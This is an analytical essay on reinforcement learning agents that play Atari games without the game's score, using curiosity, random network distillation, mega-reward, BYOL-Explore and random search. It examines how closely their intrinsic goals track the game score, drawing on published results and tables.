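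Two of the researchers describe the resulting play in the OpenAI blog post *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*. The reward spiked early in training when a new arrangement of bricks appeared, and again after several hours when the agent first cleared the whole wall. Clearing one wall is worth 432 points, so the best games scored well above the averages.

The same post reports that in Bowling, the curious agent played better than agents trained directly on the game's score. The comparison favors curiosity, however, because those agents trained on clipped rewards, which undervalue strikes.

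### Games where the score stalls or falls

Burda and colleagues report that the curious agents did worse than random play in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey. They suggest that the score may have little to do with what the agent explores, or that the agent may explore badly, but they do not say which explanation applies to which game. They add that in a few games the agents' behavior seems to minimize the score.

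Random play is hard to beat in Atlantis because the player fires fixed guns at passing ships, and random firing hits many of them. The standard random-play score is 44% of the human score, so an agent that fires less often, or at the wrong moments, can score below random play.

Pong is more informative because the agents clearly learned something. As training went on, games against the built-in opponent became longer while the score levelled off. Burda and colleagues conclude that the agent maximizes the number of bounces, so it tried to prolong the game rather than win it. The survival agent of Brown and colleagues also had reason to keep a rally going, but the curious agent did so for a different reason. After a point, the ball returns to play in much the same way whoever won it, so scoring and conceding are equally predictable, and only the rally is hard to predict. The agent therefore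 learns from curiosity to return the ball, which is most of the skill in Pong, but not to prefer winning a point to losing it.

The built-in opponent follows fixed rules, and some of the agent's skill might have come from playing against a competent partner. To test this, Burda and colleagues set up a two-player version in which one network controlled both paddles. The two sides shared the early layers, and at each step the network chose a move for each paddle. Since every point was both won and lost, the score couldn't measure skill, so they measured the length of the games instead. The rallies grew so long that the emulator reached a limit, stopped responding to the agent and began to cycle through background colors, and play collapsed. The agents had learned to rally without a reward, an end-of-game signal or a skilled opponent.

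### The noisy television

Prediction errors are a sensible guide to what is new only if experience makes them smaller. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) list four sources of error in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, a follow-up to the curiosity study:

1. The model has seen few similar examples.
2. The outcome is random.
3. The model lacks information it would need, or is too simple.
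4. The training process has failed to find the best available model.

An agent's prediction errors can come from unfamiliar situations or from randomness. Randomness leads to the noisy-television problem, in which an agent rewarded for prediction errors is drawn to a screen of static because static never becomes predictable.

More training doesn't help, as an example from *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) shows. In its grid world, half of the cells show 200 black or white pixels, redrawn at random on every visit. The best possible prediction is 0.5 for each pixel, which gives a squared error of 0.25 per pixel and 50 in total, however long the model trains. The error can fall to zero in the other half of the grid, so an agent that maximizes prediction error will end up among the random pixels.

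*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that the noisy-TV problem emerged soon after Jürgen Schmidhuber first used prediction errors as a reward in 1991. Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward decreases in the error rather than the error itself. An agent would then earn nothing for watching static, but improvement in prediction is difficult to measure at scale.

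Burda and colleagues did not see the effect in their games, so they built an environment to produce it. The agent had to find its way through a maze of nine rooms and got a single point for reaching the far room. PPO never found the goal with that reward alone. With curiosity added, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. They then put a television on a wall of the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though with enough training the agents sometimes reached the goal consistently.

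Inverse-dynamics features should ignore whatever the agent does not influence, but they may not protect against this problem because the agent changes the channel. A new picture reliably indicates that the agent pressed the button, so training a network to identify the action encourages it to keep the picture in the embedding.

The follow-up paper shows that the noisy-television problem can also occur in a real Atari game. In this experiment, the agents trained on the game's reward plus an exploration bonus, and the emulator used sticky actions (random repeats of the previous action). In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with a bonus for prediction errors ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. An agent at the boundary can't know whether one more step will take the player into the next room, and the two rooms look completely different, so the prediction error there stays high permanently.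 This agent averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for PPO with no bonus.

The same paper's alternative, random network distillation, averaged 8,152. Its bonus is the error in predicting, from the next screen, what a fixed, randomly initialized network outputs for that screen. The network always gives the same output for the same screen, so the error falls with experience.

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) tried another remedy in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*. They trained five forward models and rewarded the agent for the variance between the models' predictions. When the agent sees static, all five models learn to predict the average, so their predictions converge and the reward disappears. Without any reward from the game, this agent matched or slightly beat ordinary curiosity on the standard, nearly deterministic versions of the Atari games. It did better than ordinary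 curiosity with sticky actions and in the maze with the television.

The original study's scores are limited in what they can show because Atari games have almost no randomness, which makes them unusually favorable to prediction-error curiosity. The method performed worse when researchers added randomness. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) points out that randomness can also come from the agent's own actions, and proposes separating the unpredictable part of an outcome from the part the agent has yet to learn.

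### Did the game designers supply the information?

Burda and colleagues attribute their results to how people design games. A good game leads the player through a series of new challenges and awards points for progress. An agent that looks for novelty will therefore also earn points.

Super Mario Bros. fits this very well because progress means moving right into unseen territory. With 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, the curious agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Montezuma's Revenge also fits if the agent's bonus can cope with randomness. An agent using random network distillation found more than half of the rooms without the game's reward. Players need keys to open the doors to new rooms, and keys are worth points, so exploring also raises the score. The agent's scores were not consistently high, however, because picking up the same key again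 brings nothing new.

The explanation works less well for Breakout and Pong. Neither game has new places to reach, and the agent did not learn to win at Pong, which is the goal its designers set. Two of the other environments are also hard to explain this way, because no designer had arranged a series of challenges in them. In a simulated juggling task with one paddle and two balls, the curious agent learned to strike the balls when they came near. A simulated four-legged robot with eight joints developed something like a walk.

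A simpler explanation, which covers more of the results, is that hitting, breaking and moving things makes the future harder to predict, while failure usually returns the player to a familiar position. A curious agent will therefore score in games where points come from acting on objects and failure means a restart. This also explains the Pong result, because success in Pong leads to a restart too. It may apply to Ice Hockey, where play restarts from the center after either side scores, but that would explain a mediocre score rather than one below random play.

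Avoiding restarts explains only part of the curious agents' performance. Hansen and colleagues also ran an agent that received a small constant reward per step and could see when the game ended. It beat random play in 26 of the 47 games, while the two curious agents did so in 34 and 36. The constant-reward agent's median score was 0.7%.

Both accounts were proposed after the results were known, and the study contains no experiment that could decide between them. Under either account, the alignment is a property of the games, not the algorithm. Song and colleagues note that if someone reversed the sign of a game's rewards, the same agent would probably do worse than random play. The median of about 8% also suggests that the alignment is weak in most games.

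### The score on the screen

The agents in the 2018 study were not given the game's reward, but they saw the whole screen, where most Atari games display the score. If the forward model fails to predict a change in the digits, the agent gets a curiosity reward for scoring. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge this in their blog post and suggest that the agent did well in Bowling because the scoreboard flashes after a strike in a way that is hard to predict.

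How much this matters depends on how well the forward model learns to predict the digits. In Breakout, a brick always adds 1, 4 or 7 points depending on its row, so the new score follows from the old one and the position of the ball. A network may still predict the digits poorly from a small grey image, and the display would then keep producing a little intrinsic reward for every brick. Random features do nothing to filter out the digits, while an inverse-dynamics embedding is less likely to encode them because they seldom reveal which way the joystick just moved. The two embeddings did about equally well across the 48 games, which is some evidence that the digits were not the main source of intrinsic reward.

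The rerun by Song and colleagues is better evidence because its agents played with the score masked and still averaged 145 points in Breakout. They also averaged 156 in Bowling, the highest of the seven reward-free methods compared. Unless the mask left the flashing visible, the scoreboard cannot be the only reason curious agents score well in Bowling.

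## Agents that seek control or novelty, and how closely these goals track the score

Prediction-error curiosity rewards an agent for surprising events, whether or not the agent caused them. Song and colleagues reran that method on 18 games with the score masked, and also built an agent that tries to control as much of the screen as possible. They call its reward mega-reward, from "megalomania", and report that agents trained on it generally match both human players and PPO agents trained on the game's score.

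### How mega-reward measures control

The idea comes from research on infants, who notice which things around them respond to their movements. In Breakout, the player controls the paddle directly and the ball through the paddle. In Demon Attack, the player controls the gun directly, the bullets through the gun, and the enemies through the bullets that hit them. Song and colleagues call this indirect influence "latent control".

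The method divides the screen into a grid of 4 by 4 patches and estimates control with two networks. One network predicts which action the agent took between two successive screens. It must base this prediction on a few patches, and the weight it gives to a patch measures direct control. In Breakout, the patch with the paddle gets a high weight because the paddle's movement reveals the action.

The other network predicts each patch of the next screen from the patches of the current one. For each predicted patch, it also assigns weights that add up to 1 and measure how much each current patch influenced it. When the ball bounces off the paddle, part of the weight for the ball's next patch goes to the paddle.

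Combining the two gives the agent's accumulated control $g$ over a patch $p$:

$$g_t(p) = \rho \sum_q \alpha_t(p,q)\, g_{t-1}(q) + \alpha_t(p, a_{t-1}).$$

Here $\alpha_t(p,q)$ is the influence of the earlier patch $q$ on $p$, $\alpha_t(p,a_{t-1})$ is the direct influence of the last action, and $\rho = 0.99$ makes older influence count for slightly less. Suppose the paddle's patch has a control value of 10, the ball's has 0, and 40% of the weight for the ball's next patch falls on the paddle. The ball's value then rises to 0.99 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.96.

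The reward is the growth in control over the whole screen:

$$r_t = \sum_p \bigl(g_t(p) - g_{t-1}(p)\bigr).$$

Hitting the ball in the example therefore earns 3.96, plus or minus any change in the other patches. Control that the agent merely keeps earns nothing more, and losing control costs it reward. If $G_t$ is the total control at step $t$, the discounted return over $T$ steps is

$$\gamma^{T-1}G_T + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}G_t - G_0,$$

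so the agent does best by gaining control early and holding on to it.

Mega-reward is zero at each step if the agent's control stays constant, so, unlike a squared prediction error, it doesn't reward an agent merely for living longer. A longer game helps only if the agent can use the time to gain control. If the end of the game is hidden from the agent, dying also reduces its reward, because the restart takes away the control it had built up. Song and colleagues prepared the games in the manner of both Burda and colleagues, who hid the ends, and DQN's developers, who ended training episodes at every lost life, so it isn't clear whether their agent could see the ends.

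### Scores on 18 games

Song and colleagues trained each agent with PPO for 80 million steps and averaged its score over the last 50 episodes. They compared mega-reward with six other intrinsic rewards: curiosity, random network distillation, empowerment (the influence of the agent's actions on what it sees next), two methods that learn a set of distinct skills, and a version of mega-reward that counts only direct control. The agents trained with these six rewards received the map of controlled patches as an extra input.

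Mega-reward had the highest score in 13 of the 18 games. The table shows a selection, with human-normalised scores calculated from the standard reference values.

| Game | Mega-reward | Direct control only | Best of the six rivals | Mega-reward, human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 3,223 | 1,383 | 1,383 | 1,167% |
| Up N Down | 124,423 | 60,528 | 60,528 | 1,110% |
| Breakout | 225.3 | 125.2 | 201.4 | 776% |
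| Demon Attack | 10,294 | 7,838 | 9,259 | 558% |
| Pong | -3.29 | -17.62 | -7.23 | 49% |
| Battle Zone | 3,514 | 2,262 | 8,313 | 3% |
| Seaquest | 645.2 | 323.1 | 612.2 | 1% |
| Kung-Fu Master | 352.4 | 423.7 | 3,042 | 0.4% |
| Centipede | 2,001 | 2,034 | 4,275 | -1% |

Latent control accounts for much of this. The full version beat the direct-only version in 15 games. In Pong it lost fairly narrowly, while the direct-only version lost almost completely because rewarding only direct control gives an agent no incentive to respond to the ball.

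Song and colleagues report that mega-reward greatly outperformed professional human scores in seven games and came close in two others, and they conclude that it has generally reached human level. The results in their table seem more mixed, since the agent scored five to ten times the human reference in some games and hardly differed from random play in others. Song and colleagues took the human scores for 16 games from DQN's developers and measured those for the other two, Air Raid and Berzerk, themselves.

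They also report that mega-reward greatly outperformed PPO trained on the true reward in eight games and came close in two. That result depends on how good the PPO agent was. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) lists scores for a PPO agent trained for 200 million steps, which beat mega-reward in Asterix, Battle Zone, Beam Rider, Berzerk, Bowling, Breakout and Centipede, often by a large factor. Mega-reward scored higher in Demon Attack, 10,294 to 8,229. In Breakout, PPO scored 299, so mega-reward closed about three quarters of the gap between random play and a well-trained PPO agent without ever receiving the game's reward.

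Mega-reward fails in several kinds of games. Its 4 by 4 grid is too coarse for games with very small objects and too fine for games with very large ones. In games like Pitfall, where the agent's movement changes the whole view, every patch appears to be under the agent's direct control. When a game ends with a few seconds of flashing screen, the agent learns to kill itself, because dying appears to bring the entire screen under its control.

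In another experiment, Song and colleagues trained agents on mega-reward for 10 million steps and then on the game's reward for another 10 million. In 14 of the 18 games, this brought larger improvements than pretraining with a world model, a network that learns to predict the game. Even where mega-reward doesn't lead to a high score by itself, the skills agents gain from it can make it easier to learn from the game's reward.

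### The masked score and the Pong illustration

Song and colleagues masked the displayed score in every game, but one of their illustrations, which follows eleven frames of Pong, doesn't fit with this. The method treats only the bat as controlled before the agent hits the ball, and both the bat and the ball afterwards. When the opponent misses, Song and colleagues list the displayed score as a third controlled object.

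A masked display cannot change, so the agent cannot control it. The illustration may have been made without the mask, or the mask may have hidden the display from the policy but not from the networks that compute the reward. The paper doesn't explain which.

If the reward networks' input included the score display, the agent was to some extent rewarded for scoring, because winning a point would change the digits and add a controlled patch. The Pong result suggests that any such reward was weak, though Pong is only one game. The agent lost by about three points per game on average, while a PPO agent trained on the true reward usually wins easily. Training the same agent with and without the mask would show how much the digits contribute, but the published comparison doesn't include that test.

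A mask hides only the score digits. The agent still sees bricks vanish and enemies explode, and a reward for control responds to those events. Masking therefore removes one simple source of information about the score, but other things on the screen can still be closely tied to it.

### What happens if the score is negated

Song and colleagues themselves raise the most serious objection to tests of this kind. They write that evaluating reward-free agents by the game's score "may be an ill-defined problem". If the score were negated, the same agent would probably do worse than random play.

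In fact this is certain for any game where the agent beats random play. Its training never involved the score, so negating the score doesn't change its behavior. If it scores $S$ and random play scores $S_\text{random}$, its advantage changes from $S - S_\text{random}$ to

$$(-S) - (-S_\text{random}) = -(S - S_\text{random}).$$

With the reward negated, the mega-reward agent would get -225.3 in Breakout and random play would get -1.7. In Centipede, where the agent did slightly worse than random play, it would do slightly better. A PPO agent trained on the negated reward would behave quite differently from one trained on the original. In Breakout, it would learn to miss the ball and score near zero, the best possible result.

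A reward-free agent does exactly as well as random play when its results are averaged over a scoring rule and its negation. Its good scores must therefore come from a match between its goal and the scoring rule, and that match existed before training. Part of the match comes from the design of the games, as it does for curiosity, and part comes from the researchers, who know what games are like when they invent a goal and can compare goals by their scores afterwards. Song and colleagues, for example, supported their choice of a 4 by 4 grid with a test on Breakout. The agent learns how to pursue the goal from its own play.

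One reply to this objection is that nobody plays Atari with negated scores. Real games are a small and rather uniform set, and finding one goal that fits many of them is useful, particularly for pretraining. Song and colleagues respond in roughly this way, setting the objection aside as a possible flaw in the problem definition and pointing to the practical uses. But they also conclude that mega-reward is as informative as the rewards the designers wrote. That is too strong, because an agent could learn from the game's reward, but not from mega-reward, that the rules had changed.

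### BYOL-Explore without the game's reward

Novelty seeking can succeed in games where control-seeking agents have not been tested. In *BYOL-Explore*, Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022) trained agents on the ten Atari games that researchers usually treat as the hardest to explore. For their main results, they combined a novelty reward with the game's reward, but they also ran the agent on the novelty reward alone.

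BYOL-Explore is a form of prediction-error curiosity. An encoder turns each screen into 512 numbers, and a network with a memory of the game so far predicts the encodings of the next eight screens from the agent's actions. The target encodings come from a second encoder whose weights slowly follow those of the first, so, unlike random features, they improve gradually with training. The reward for reaching a screen is the sum of the errors in all the earlier predictions of it. The method then subtracts the average reward and replaces negative results with zero, so only the more surprising steps give a reward.

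The table shows each agent's highest average score during training. RND is random network distillation, and ICM is curiosity with inverse-dynamics features. The last column comes from the paper's main experiment and shows scores for the same learning algorithm trained only on the game's reward.

| Game | Human | BYOL-Explore, novelty only | RND, novelty only | ICM, novelty only | Game's reward only |
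|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 7,128 | 10,965 | 1,442 | 692 | 18,253 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 12.9 | 9.9 | 15.7 | 34.0 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 796 | 955 | 1,040 | 13,541 |
| Hero | 30,826 | 22,079 | 16,964 | 2,567 | 37,236 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 5,147 | 2,306 | 3 | 160 |
| Pitfall | 6,464 | 1,499 | -84 | -8 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 5,496 | 4,309 | 469 | 5,705 |
| Q*bert | 13,455 | 200,081 | 12,233 | 1,062 | 91,921 |
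| Solaris | 12,327 | 4,298 | 2,897 | 2,852 | 8,148 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 101 | 400 | 158 | 671 |

Without the game's reward, BYOL-Explore passed the human reference in Alien, Montezuma's Revenge and Q*bert, and it beat both RND and ICM in seven games. It also outscored the agent trained on the game's reward in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Q*bert, and nearly matched it in Private Eye. Points in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall are so hard to find that an agent without an exploration bonus seldom gets any, and therefore learns very little from the game's reward.

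In other games, the game's reward still makes a large difference to the score. In Gravitar, the agent trained on this reward scored 17 times as much as BYOL-Explore did without it. In Alien, adding the game's reward to BYOL-Explore's own raised its score from 10,965 to 124,524.

Three features of the experiment make the novelty-only scores look better. One is that Guo and colleagues report each agent's best score during training, which means they use the true score to choose when to judge an agent that never trained on it. This matters most if performance fluctuates.

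The agents could also tell when an episode ended because the novelty reward stopped there, which gave them a reason to stay alive. Guo and colleagues describe this as a handicap because it makes the agent explore more cautiously. Their agent still reached more than 20 rooms on average in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 17 in the best published RND result. Caution may well have helped in Q*bert, though, where the agent that Brown and colleagues rewarded only for staying alive scored 17,074, above the human reference.

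The games were also close to deterministic. *Curiosity in Hindsight* retested BYOL-Explore in Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions. The agent stopped making progress almost immediately when trained on novelty alone. A modified version that removes the unpredictable part of each outcome explored most of the rooms.

Guo and colleagues also tested their agent on eight 3-D tasks outside Atari, where it had to handle objects in a particular order to reach an apple. With the task's reward included, the agent did well on five of them. With novelty alone, it got some reward on only two. Seeking novelty is much less likely to lead to reward when only one specific sequence of actions earns it than when a game gives points for many kinds of progress.

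### Later reward-free agents

Most other recent results are well below the BYOL-Explore scores. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Memory-based Curiosity*, trained two networks to imitate a third, slowly changing one, and rewarded the agent for reaching screens on which the two imitators disagreed. After 50 million steps without the game's reward, the agent scored 492 in Alien, 739 in Kangaroo and 602 in Ms. Pac-Man, which are human-normalised scores of 4%, 23% and 4%. With the game's reward added and twice as many steps, the same method scored 2,589, 10,760 and 2,752.

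*Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (Santana, Costa and Colombini, 2025) tested a curious agent on 18 games. The agent's forward model consists of small modules that compete for attention, some describing the current screen and others predicting the next. The agent beat the paper's version of the 2018 curiosity agent in 16 games, scoring 1,358 against 380 in Ms. Pac-Man and 47,540 against 9,800 in Atlantis. It passed the human reference score only in Atlantis.

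However, their curiosity baseline was unusually weak. It scored 110 in Asterix and 80 in Kung-Fu Master, both below random play, perhaps because they had changed how it scaled the images. Song and colleagues got much higher scores when they reran the same method.

| Game | Santana and colleagues, new agent | Santana and colleagues, curiosity baseline | Song and colleagues, curiosity rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
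| Asterix | 2,465 | 110 | 1,003 |
| Battle Zone | 6,300 | 1,900 | 4,625 |
| Beam Rider | 988 | 348 | 864 |
| Centipede | 6,128 | 1,621 | 3,262 |
| James Bond | 245 | 35 | 603 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 510 | 80 | 3,042 |
| Robotank | 7.8 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Seaquest | 402 | 88 | 422 |

The new agent beats the rerun in five of these eight games instead of all eight, usually by a smaller margin. The setups differ in other ways too, so this is only a rough check.

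Santana and colleagues treated death as the end of an episode, so their agent again had an incentive to survive. They attribute its high scores in games such as Asterix and River Raid to its efforts to stay alive, which let it see more of the game. That may be right, but without an agent trained on a constant reward for comparison, there is no way to separate the modules' contribution from that of the end-of-episode signal.

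The clearest case of an agent trained without the score beating one trained on it comes from outside Atari, in NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. *Motif* (2023) built an intrinsic reward from a language model's preferences between situations in the game. Agents trained on this reward alone collected more points than agents trained directly on the score. The information clearly came from the language model, which had already learned something about what progress in such a game looks like.

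Researchers often judge these agents by score even when they are studying something else. Guo and colleagues used it as a stand-in for exploration, because an agent usually has to visit many parts of a game to collect many points. Hugessen and colleagues used it to measure emergent behavior when they compared their agent with random play and a reward-trained agent on five simplified Atari games. *Information Content Exploration* (2023) reports that its novelty measure correlates closely with reward in Pong and Breakout, and attributes this to the games being deterministic and fully visible.

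### Measuring the match directly

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) measured how closely such goals track the score without training a new agent for each goal. They recorded the training of existing agents, then calculated how well each one had met several goals, whether or not it had been trained on them.

The study used seven agents: one that does nothing, one that plays at random, PPO trained on the score, and ICM and RND, each trained with and without the score. Each agent played 100 million frames of Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge. Five of the seven also played 12 million frames of Minecraft, where the task was to chop wood. In total, there were 26 agent-environment pairs and about 2.1 billion steps.

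Their appendix gives each agent's average reward per step over its whole training run, which allows an unusually direct comparison. The table converts these averages to points per 1,000 steps.

| Agent | Breakout | Seaquest | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 7.1 | 154.6 | 0.3 |
| ICM, no score | 69.5 | 178.9 | 0.0 |
| RND, no score | 78.6 | 142.4 | 216.3 |
| PPO, score only | 57.6 | 763.8 | 0.3 |
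| ICM with score | 130.2 | 1,737.9 | 1,062.0 |
| RND with score | 74.3 | 1,099.3 | 4,237.4 |

In Breakout, both reward-free agents earned points faster than PPO trained on the score. Adding the score to RND made almost no difference, although it nearly doubled the rate for ICM. In Seaquest, the reward-free agents did about as well as random play, and every agent that received the score did several times better. So Breakout would be a poor place to test how much an agent depends on its reward, and Seaquest a much better one. (The PPO agent came from a different software library than the ICM and RND agents, so small gaps between them mean little.)

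In these Seaquest results, curious agents earned points no faster than random play, which suggests that the higher totals reported elsewhere come from surviving longer. For example, the curiosity agent in the rerun by Song and colleagues scored 422 per game, about six times as much as random play.

To calculate the goals, Matusch and colleagues shrank every screen to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness and counted how often each agent moved from one image to another after each action. From these counts they derived three intrinsic objectives:

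- *Input entropy*, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of time the agent spent seeing image $i$. It is high when the agent sees many different images about equally often.
- *Information gain*, which measures how much the recorded play narrows down the rules for which image follows which action.
- *Empowerment*, which measures how much the next image reveals about the action the agent has just taken.

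They also measured similarity to human play as the number of images that both the agent and human players saw, divided by the number that either saw. The table shows how strongly each objective correlates with the game's reward in each environment, and with reward and human similarity across all 26 pairs.

| Objective | Breakout | Seaquest | Montezuma | Minecraft | Reward, all 26 | Human similarity, all 26 |
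|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Empowerment | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.66 |

Matusch and colleagues conclude that all three objectives track human behavior better than they track the score, and they recommend intrinsic objectives for agents meant to behave like human players.

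### What 26 points can show

The pooled correlations with reward are statistically significant but imprecise. If the 26 points were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.19 to 0.77 for input entropy and from 0.03 to 0.69 for empowerment, so the order of the three objectives could easily be different in another sample. The points aren't independent, because the same few agents appear in every environment. Matusch and colleagues describe the correlations within single environments as exploratory, since each uses only five or seven agents.

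The pooled figure also conceals how much the environments differ. It works out as the average of the four separate correlations, weighted by the number of agents:

$$\frac{7(0.85) + 7(0.28) + 7(0.19) + 5(0.98)}{26} = 0.54.$$

No environment has a correlation near 0.54. Entropy tracks reward closely in Breakout and Minecraft but hardly at all in Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge.

Much of the correlation between entropy and reward also comes from the agent that does nothing. It has the lowest entropy in every environment and earns no reward, so it raises the correlation even if the other agents show no pattern. When this agent is left out, using the values in the appendix, the correlation stays at 0.85 in Breakout but falls from 0.28 to -0.13 in Seaquest and from 0.19 to -0.12 in Montezuma's Revenge. In Minecraft, the other four agents, including random play, all earned between 0.0011 and 0.0013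 per step, so the correlation of 0.98 reflects little more than the gap between them and the agent that does nothing. Those rewards are rounded too coarsely for an exact recalculation, but even a perfect correlation in Minecraft would leave the pooled value at about 0.35, which is not significant for the remaining 22 points.

The correlation between entropy and human similarity is more robust. Without the idle agent, it is still 0.80 in Breakout and 0.62 in Seaquest, though only 0.05 in Montezuma's Revenge. It also changes less under an alternative definition of similarity, dropping from 0.89 to 0.77, while the correlation between human similarity and reward drops from 0.67 to 0.26. Matusch and colleagues caution that the dataset of human play is small and that they don't know what instructions the players received.

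A correlation across existing agents also doesn't show how an agent trained on the objective would behave. In Breakout, random play had the highest empowerment of all seven agents, because almost every action moves the paddle and so shows up in the next image. An agent that maximized this version of empowerment would have no reason to hit the ball. The measure covers only one step ahead, so it misses the latent control that made such a difference to mega-reward in Breakout and Pong.

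In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), Lidayan, Du and colleagues repeated this kind of analysis with people. Adults and children played Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without being told its goals or shown a score. Players with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements, but information gain had no consistent relationship with achievements. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing.

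They also trained 13 agents on each of three rewards, one based on entropy, one based on information gain and one tailored to the game's achievements. The agents with the tailored reward beat the others on most measures of exploration. The agents trained on the entropy-based reward had less entropy than the other trained agents, so training an agent even on a goal that tracks success in people may not make the agent succeed.

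## Picking the best of many random networks

Random search uses the game score but never updates a network's weights, unlike curiosity-driven agents, which ignore the score and update their weights to pursue another goal. It fills a network with random weights, has it play, records the score and repeats this with new random networks until time runs out. It then keeps the network that scored best. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) tested this method in *Deep Neuroevolution*, and the network it kept outscored DQN in three of 13 Atari games.

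Random search was a control in this paper, which is mainly about a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with 1,000 random networks, keeps the 20 best, fills the next generation with slightly altered copies of them, and repeats this for many generations. In Skiing and Venture, it overtook a fully trained DQN in the first generation, before it had altered any networks. Such and colleagues therefore asked whether the algorithm was doing more than picking lucky networks.

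### The random-search experiment

The networks had the same structure as DQN's, with more than four million weights. Such and colleagues chose nine of the 13 games because an earlier method had done notably well or badly in them, and took the other four in alphabetical order. The 13 games do not include Breakout or Pong.

Each run lasted about a billion frames, or 250 million decisions. No game could last more than 20,000 frames, so a run contained at least 50,000 games. The best of that many scores is always partly due to luck, so Such and colleagues retested the winning network on 200 new games and averaged the scores. They report the median of five runs.

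The table compares random search with the genetic algorithm and three other trained agents. A3C is a policy-gradient method that plays many copies of a game in parallel. Evolution strategies (ES) try many small random changes to the weights and shift the weights towards the changes that scored well. The first two columns come from *The Arcade Learning Environment* and give the score for random play and the best score from holding a single action for the whole game. That paper used somewhat different test conditions and a different scale for Skiing scores.

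| Game | Random play | Best single action | Random search | DQN | ES | A3C | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 70 | 160 | 1,164 | 797 | 370 | 191 | 4,536 |
| Skiing | – | – | -7,679 | -13,062 | -15,443 | -10,911 | -6,502 |
| Venture | 0 | 0 | 488 | 163 | 760 | 23 | 969 |
| Amidar | 1 | 31 | 143 | 978 | 112 | 264 | 263 |
| Enduro | 0 | 9 | 36 | 729 | 95 | -82 | 60 |
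| Gravitar | 205 | 0 | 431 | 473 | 805 | 304 | 476 |
| Kangaroo | 44 | 200 | 1,099 | 7,259 | 11,200 | 94 | 3,790 |
| Assault | 334 | 357 | 649 | 4,280 | 1,674 | 5,475 | 714 |
| Asterix | 288 | 650 | 1,197 | 4,359 | 1,440 | 22,140 | 1,850 |
| Asteroids | 1,527 | 140 | 1,307 | 1,365 | 1,562 | 4,475 | 1,661 |
| Atlantis | 33,058 | 1,500 | 26,371 | 279,987 | 1,267,410 | 911,091 | 76,273 |
| Seaquest | 108 | 160 | 503 | 5,861 | 1,390 | 2,355 | 798 |
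| Zaxxon | 0 | 0 | 2,538 | 5,363 | 6,380 | 24,622 | 6,180 |

Random search beat DQN in Frostbite, Skiing and Venture. It also beat ES in Amidar, Frostbite and Skiing, and A3C in six games. It took one to four hours, while DQN took seven to ten days despite using only a fifth as many frames. The comparison with A3C is the least reliable, because the A3C scores come from games that began partway through a human player's game.

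Random search did badly in other games, reaching 15% of the DQN score in Assault and about 9% in Seaquest and Atlantis. The genetic algorithm beat random search in all 13 games, significantly in nine, so repeated selection and alteration improved on a single round of selection.

### The network that built an igloo

In Frostbite, the player jumps across rows of drifting ice to build an igloo block by block while avoiding enemies. Entering the finished igloo earns a large reward. One random network jumped down four rows and back up three times, completed the igloo and entered it immediately. It then did the same on the next, harder level and collected food for extra points on the way. It scored 3,620, more than four times DQN's average. This result was exceptional, and the median run produced a network that scored only 1,164.

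To check whether the network had just found a fixed sequence of moves that happened to fit one game, Such and colleagues tested it on 200 games that began with a random number of idle steps, up to 30. Its median score was still 3,170. That is decent evidence that the network responds to the screen, because the ice is in a different place after each delay. But the delays allow only about 30 different starting points, so if the network always chooses the same action for the same screen, many of the 200 games were exact repeats. Machado and colleagues also point out that the game is as deterministic as before once the idle steps end. The test therefore doesn't show how the network would handle an unexpected change in the middle of a jump.

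### How little of the score it uses

Random search plays tens of thousands of games, but the scores affect the result only by determining which network wins. If someone numbers the candidates from 1 to $N$, the winner's number takes $\log_2 N$ binary digits to write down, so the scores can contribute at most

$$\log_2 N \text{ bits}$$

to the final network. For 50,000 candidates this is 15.6 bits, and for a million it would be about 20. Everything else in the network comes from the random number generator, the fixed structure and the screens it sees as it plays.

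DQN gets far more information. In 200 million frames it makes 50 million decisions, each followed by a clipped reward of -1, 0 or 1. If one decision in a hundred brought a point, the full reward record would contain about four million bits. DQN's problem in Frostbite, Skiing and Venture was therefore how it used information about the score, not a shortage of it.

The genetic algorithm is somewhere in between. Such and colleagues store each network as a list of seeds, numbers from which the computer can regenerate the random weights and every later alteration. Each generation adds at most 28 bits to the list. The Frostbite runs had gone through roughly 170 generations after a billion frames, so fewer than 5,000 bits describe the winning network. The scores contributed at most this much information, which was enough to raise the result from 1,164 to 4,536.

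These figures depend on choosing among whole networks, not just on keeping the weights random. In *Slot Machines* (Aladago and Torresani, 2021), an image-recognition network also has only random weights, but training picks each connection's weight separately from eight random values. This takes three bits per weight, or about 12 million bits for a network of the size that Such and colleagues used. One *Slot Machines* network correctly classified 91% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The choice among its random values contained a great deal of information about the task.

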